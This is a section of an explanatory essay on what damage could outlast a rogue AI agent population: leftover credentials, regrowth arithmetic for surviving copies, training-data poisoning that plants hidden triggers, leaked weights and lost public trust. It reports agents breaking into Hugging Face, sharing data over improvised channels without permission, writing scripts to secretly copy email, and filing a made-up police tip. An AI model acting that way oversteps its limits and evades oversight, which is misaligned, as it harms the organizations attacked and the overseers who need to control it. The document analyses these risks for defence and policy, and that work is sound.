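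Responders can deal with leftover access by searching for every trace or by rebuilding the affected systems. Searching is unreliable when there are many traces. If responders had a 95% chance of finding each of 22 hidden accounts, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all would be 0.95²², or about 32%. Rebuilding from clean copies removes accounts and software that nobody has found. OpenAI started fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. Hugging Face had closed the flaws used for entry, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials by 16 July, three days after the attack ended, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company also checked the software it publishes and found it clean.

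Rebuilding helps only when a system's owners know that something is wrong, and many exposed credentials still work because nobody has thought to replace them. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a case from May 2026 in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials. If a large rogue population published the credentials it stole, later agents could use them for years.

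### Regrowth from a small remnant

Leftover access would matter most if some of the agents also survived. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from any observed population. Suppose that 100,000 rogue copies are running and that responders shut down 99.9% of them. That leaves 100. If the survivors double every week, the number after n weeks is:

copies = 100 × 2ⁿ

After nine weeks there are 51,200 copies, and after ten there are 102,400, more than at the old peak.

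The regrowth would be easy to miss in its early weeks. If nobody noticed it until 10,000 copies were running, about 6.6 of the ten weeks would already have passed.

As with an invasive remnant, removing more of the population at the start would only delay its return, and steady pressure afterwards would achieve more. Suppose the copies double each week and responders then shut down a fixed share of them. The population shrinks only if that share is above 50%. At 60%, it shrinks by a fifth each week, and 100 copies fall to less than one in about 21 weeks. At 45%, it grows by a tenth each week and regains its peak in about 73 weeks.

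Doubling every week is a lot to assume, because the surviving AIs would still have to pay for new hardware after responders had patched systems and cancelled stolen credentials.

### Text that enters later training data

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. A rogue population would produce text, including messages, adverts, reviews and computer code. Some of this would remain online after the agents had gone, and developers could collect it for training. Unlike altered soil, which usually recovers a little each year, archived web pages don't change with time.

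Even a small amount of bad text in such a large collection can affect the models trained on it. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes on ordinary text mixed with a few doctored documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The effect depended on the number of doctored documents rather than their share of the total, so adding clean text may not solve the problem.

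The models in that experiment learned a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish when they met a particular phrase, and the researchers cautioned that the result might not extend to much larger models or to more dangerous behaviour. The researchers also designed the documents to work together. Most of a rogue population's output would not be designed that way, so it would be less likely to plant one specific behaviour. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what agents could do deliberately than of the accidental effects of their ordinary writing.

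Models can also pick up habits during training. When OpenAI took its compromised server offline on 5 July, it also ended the message board there. The agents that started a new board three days later ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was still up. OpenAI's retrospective review later found that agents had in rare cases learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. The more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents without permission, rose sharply over one training run.

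OpenAI concludes that this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. If so, deleting the messages didn't remove the habit, because the habit was in the model. Researchers could test this by training an otherwise identical model without access to a message board and seeing whether its agents build one anyway.

A developer can repair a contaminated model by returning to a version from before the contamination, filtering the data and training again. OpenAI now plans to filter machine-written training data more strictly. But filtering depends on recognizing what to remove, and a doctored document can look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the phrase that triggers the hidden behaviour. Contamination can also spread if developers use one model's output to train another. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running both the model behind the attack and the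 models derived from it, which suggests it took a related risk seriously.

New training can have side effects too. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behavior came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

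### Leaked models, code and methods

A leaked file can spread faster than its owner can respond. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026) describes how a routine update in March 2026 accidentally included the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Within hours, developers had copied roughly 512,000 lines of it. This leak was a human mistake and involved code rather than a model, but a model's weights are also a file. If a rogue population published its own weights, or the software that coordinated its agents, the release would be as hard to undo.

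The odds are even worse here than in the calculation for hidden accounts. If 100 people hold a copy and the owner has a 95% chance of getting each one deleted, the chance of getting them all deleted is about 0.6%, and one remaining copy is enough to supply everyone else.

Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of the Claude incidents. OpenAI kept the model behind the Hugging Face attack but moved its saved versions to restricted storage. Finding every version took time even within one company, and the last one turned up six days after staff had reported everything shut down. Copies outside a company would have no single owner who could search for them.

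Methods can spread without any transfer of files. During the attack, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced a technique that agents running on OpenAI's unreleased model had used against Hugging Face. OpenAI expects criminals to refine groups of attacking agents and use them deliberately against organizations.

Fixing the underlying flaws removes most of a leaked method's value. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the maker of the compromised server software has published a release listing eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Customers who install it are safer than they were before the incident, but attackers can now use the public list to target those who don't.

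Investigators face a similar trade-off when they publish what happened. Willison calls Hugging Face's detailed timeline of the attack a crash course in modern security, but it could teach attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic planned to release one lightly edited transcript but held back the others to protect the organizations involved.

A fix also applies only to a particular flaw. Attackers could use the same model to look for new ones, so leaked weights would remain useful long after the methods in circulation had stopped working.

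### Institutions, trust and dependence

People would change their laws, habits and tools in response to a rogue population, and many of those changes would outlast it. Some would be improvements, which makes this kind of residue different from the others.

A few changes are already visible. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that California is one of a dozen states suing OpenAI over an alleged lack of safety measures, and that its complaint of 17 November refers to the Hugging Face attack. The messaging service Signal has blocked screenshots to restrict AI agents built into phones. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, calls this remedy incomplete because agents might reach messages in other ways. If the restriction stays, it will limit users as well as agents. Signal was responding to authorized products, but a rogue population would create the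 same kind of pressure on a larger scale.

Trust may be harder to restore than a server. On 18 July, a Claude model sent a made-up witness report through an online form that Philadelphia police use to collect information on unsolved murders. According to *AI извън контрол* ("AI out of control"), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the model was carrying out random actions on web pages and had been instructed not to submit anything destructive. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

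Police can delete a false tip if someone identifies it. The larger problem is that if a rogue population sent thousands of them, officers would have reason to doubt genuine witnesses, and might keep doubting them after the agents had stopped. People can also suspect AI involvement in events it had nothing to do with, as they did in the November outages.

How people describe the agents may affect how people respond to them. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) observes that the message board looked eerily like people talking, and that one commentator's description of the agents as a "civilization" was controversial. If the public thinks of the agents as a hostile nation, it may demand different laws than if it thinks of them as faulty software.

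Defending against agents may also make people more dependent on AI. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish the company's investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and it advises other defenders to have one ready.

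Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. An organization that had survived a much larger attack would probably be even less able to check the evidence by hand.

People could also come to depend on a rogue population directly. If it earned income by selling software or customer support under false names, its customers might come to rely on those services. Shutting down the agents would then interrupt ordinary business, and some customers might resist the shutdown. This is speculation, but it follows from the population's need for income.

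Courts, regulators and companies can rebuild trust by disclosing incidents promptly and letting outsiders check their claims. Nobody knows how long that would take. Reports on the 2026 incidents give the dates when accounts were deleted and passwords were replaced, but they don't measure whether the people affected trust the systems again.

### The case that most of the damage is repairable

Computers are easier to restore than ecosystems because people can copy most of what is on them. A company with a clean backup can restore a server exactly, whereas nobody can bring back the Guam flycatcher. The company also doesn't have to wait for recolonization from nearby, as an ecosystem might. It can replace every credential at once, including any that were stolen without its knowledge.

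The 2026 incidents support this optimism. Hugging Face completed its main repairs within three days of the attack and found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July. An automatic system removed the malicious package after only about an hour, without detecting that an AI had written it.

Defenders can also learn from an attack and share the fix, which can leave the world better protected than before. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that instructions and software like those in its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. A developer may therefore be able to correct dangerous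 behavior quickly while it prepares a better model.

Society already lives with a permanent population of hostile software. Sourbut estimates that cybercrime causes trillions of dollars in damage worldwide each year, but considers it largely manageable because defenders keep finding and fixing weaknesses. A collapsed rogue AI population might add to that damage for a time without changing its nature. Most victims would lose money and weeks of work, and then recover.

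This argument is strong for damaged systems and stolen passwords. It also holds for contaminated models, as long as the developer knows when the contamination began and still has clean data from before then. It does not apply to deaths, private information that strangers have already read, or model weights that other people hold. Backups and new passwords also cannot restore a witness's credibility with the police.

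The argument also assumes there are enough people to do the repairs. The incidents of 2026 affected a handful of organizations, and the companies running the agents could switch them off. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a September essay quoted by IBTimes UK that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast from the head of a company that builds such models.

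Even a much smaller attack could overwhelm the people who clean up after it. Suppose that 10,000 organizations each need a specialist team for two weeks and that only 500 teams are available. The last organizations would get their systems back after 40 weeks. A remnant that doubled every week, as in the earlier illustration, would return to its peak in ten weeks, and it could use the systems that nobody had yet repaired.
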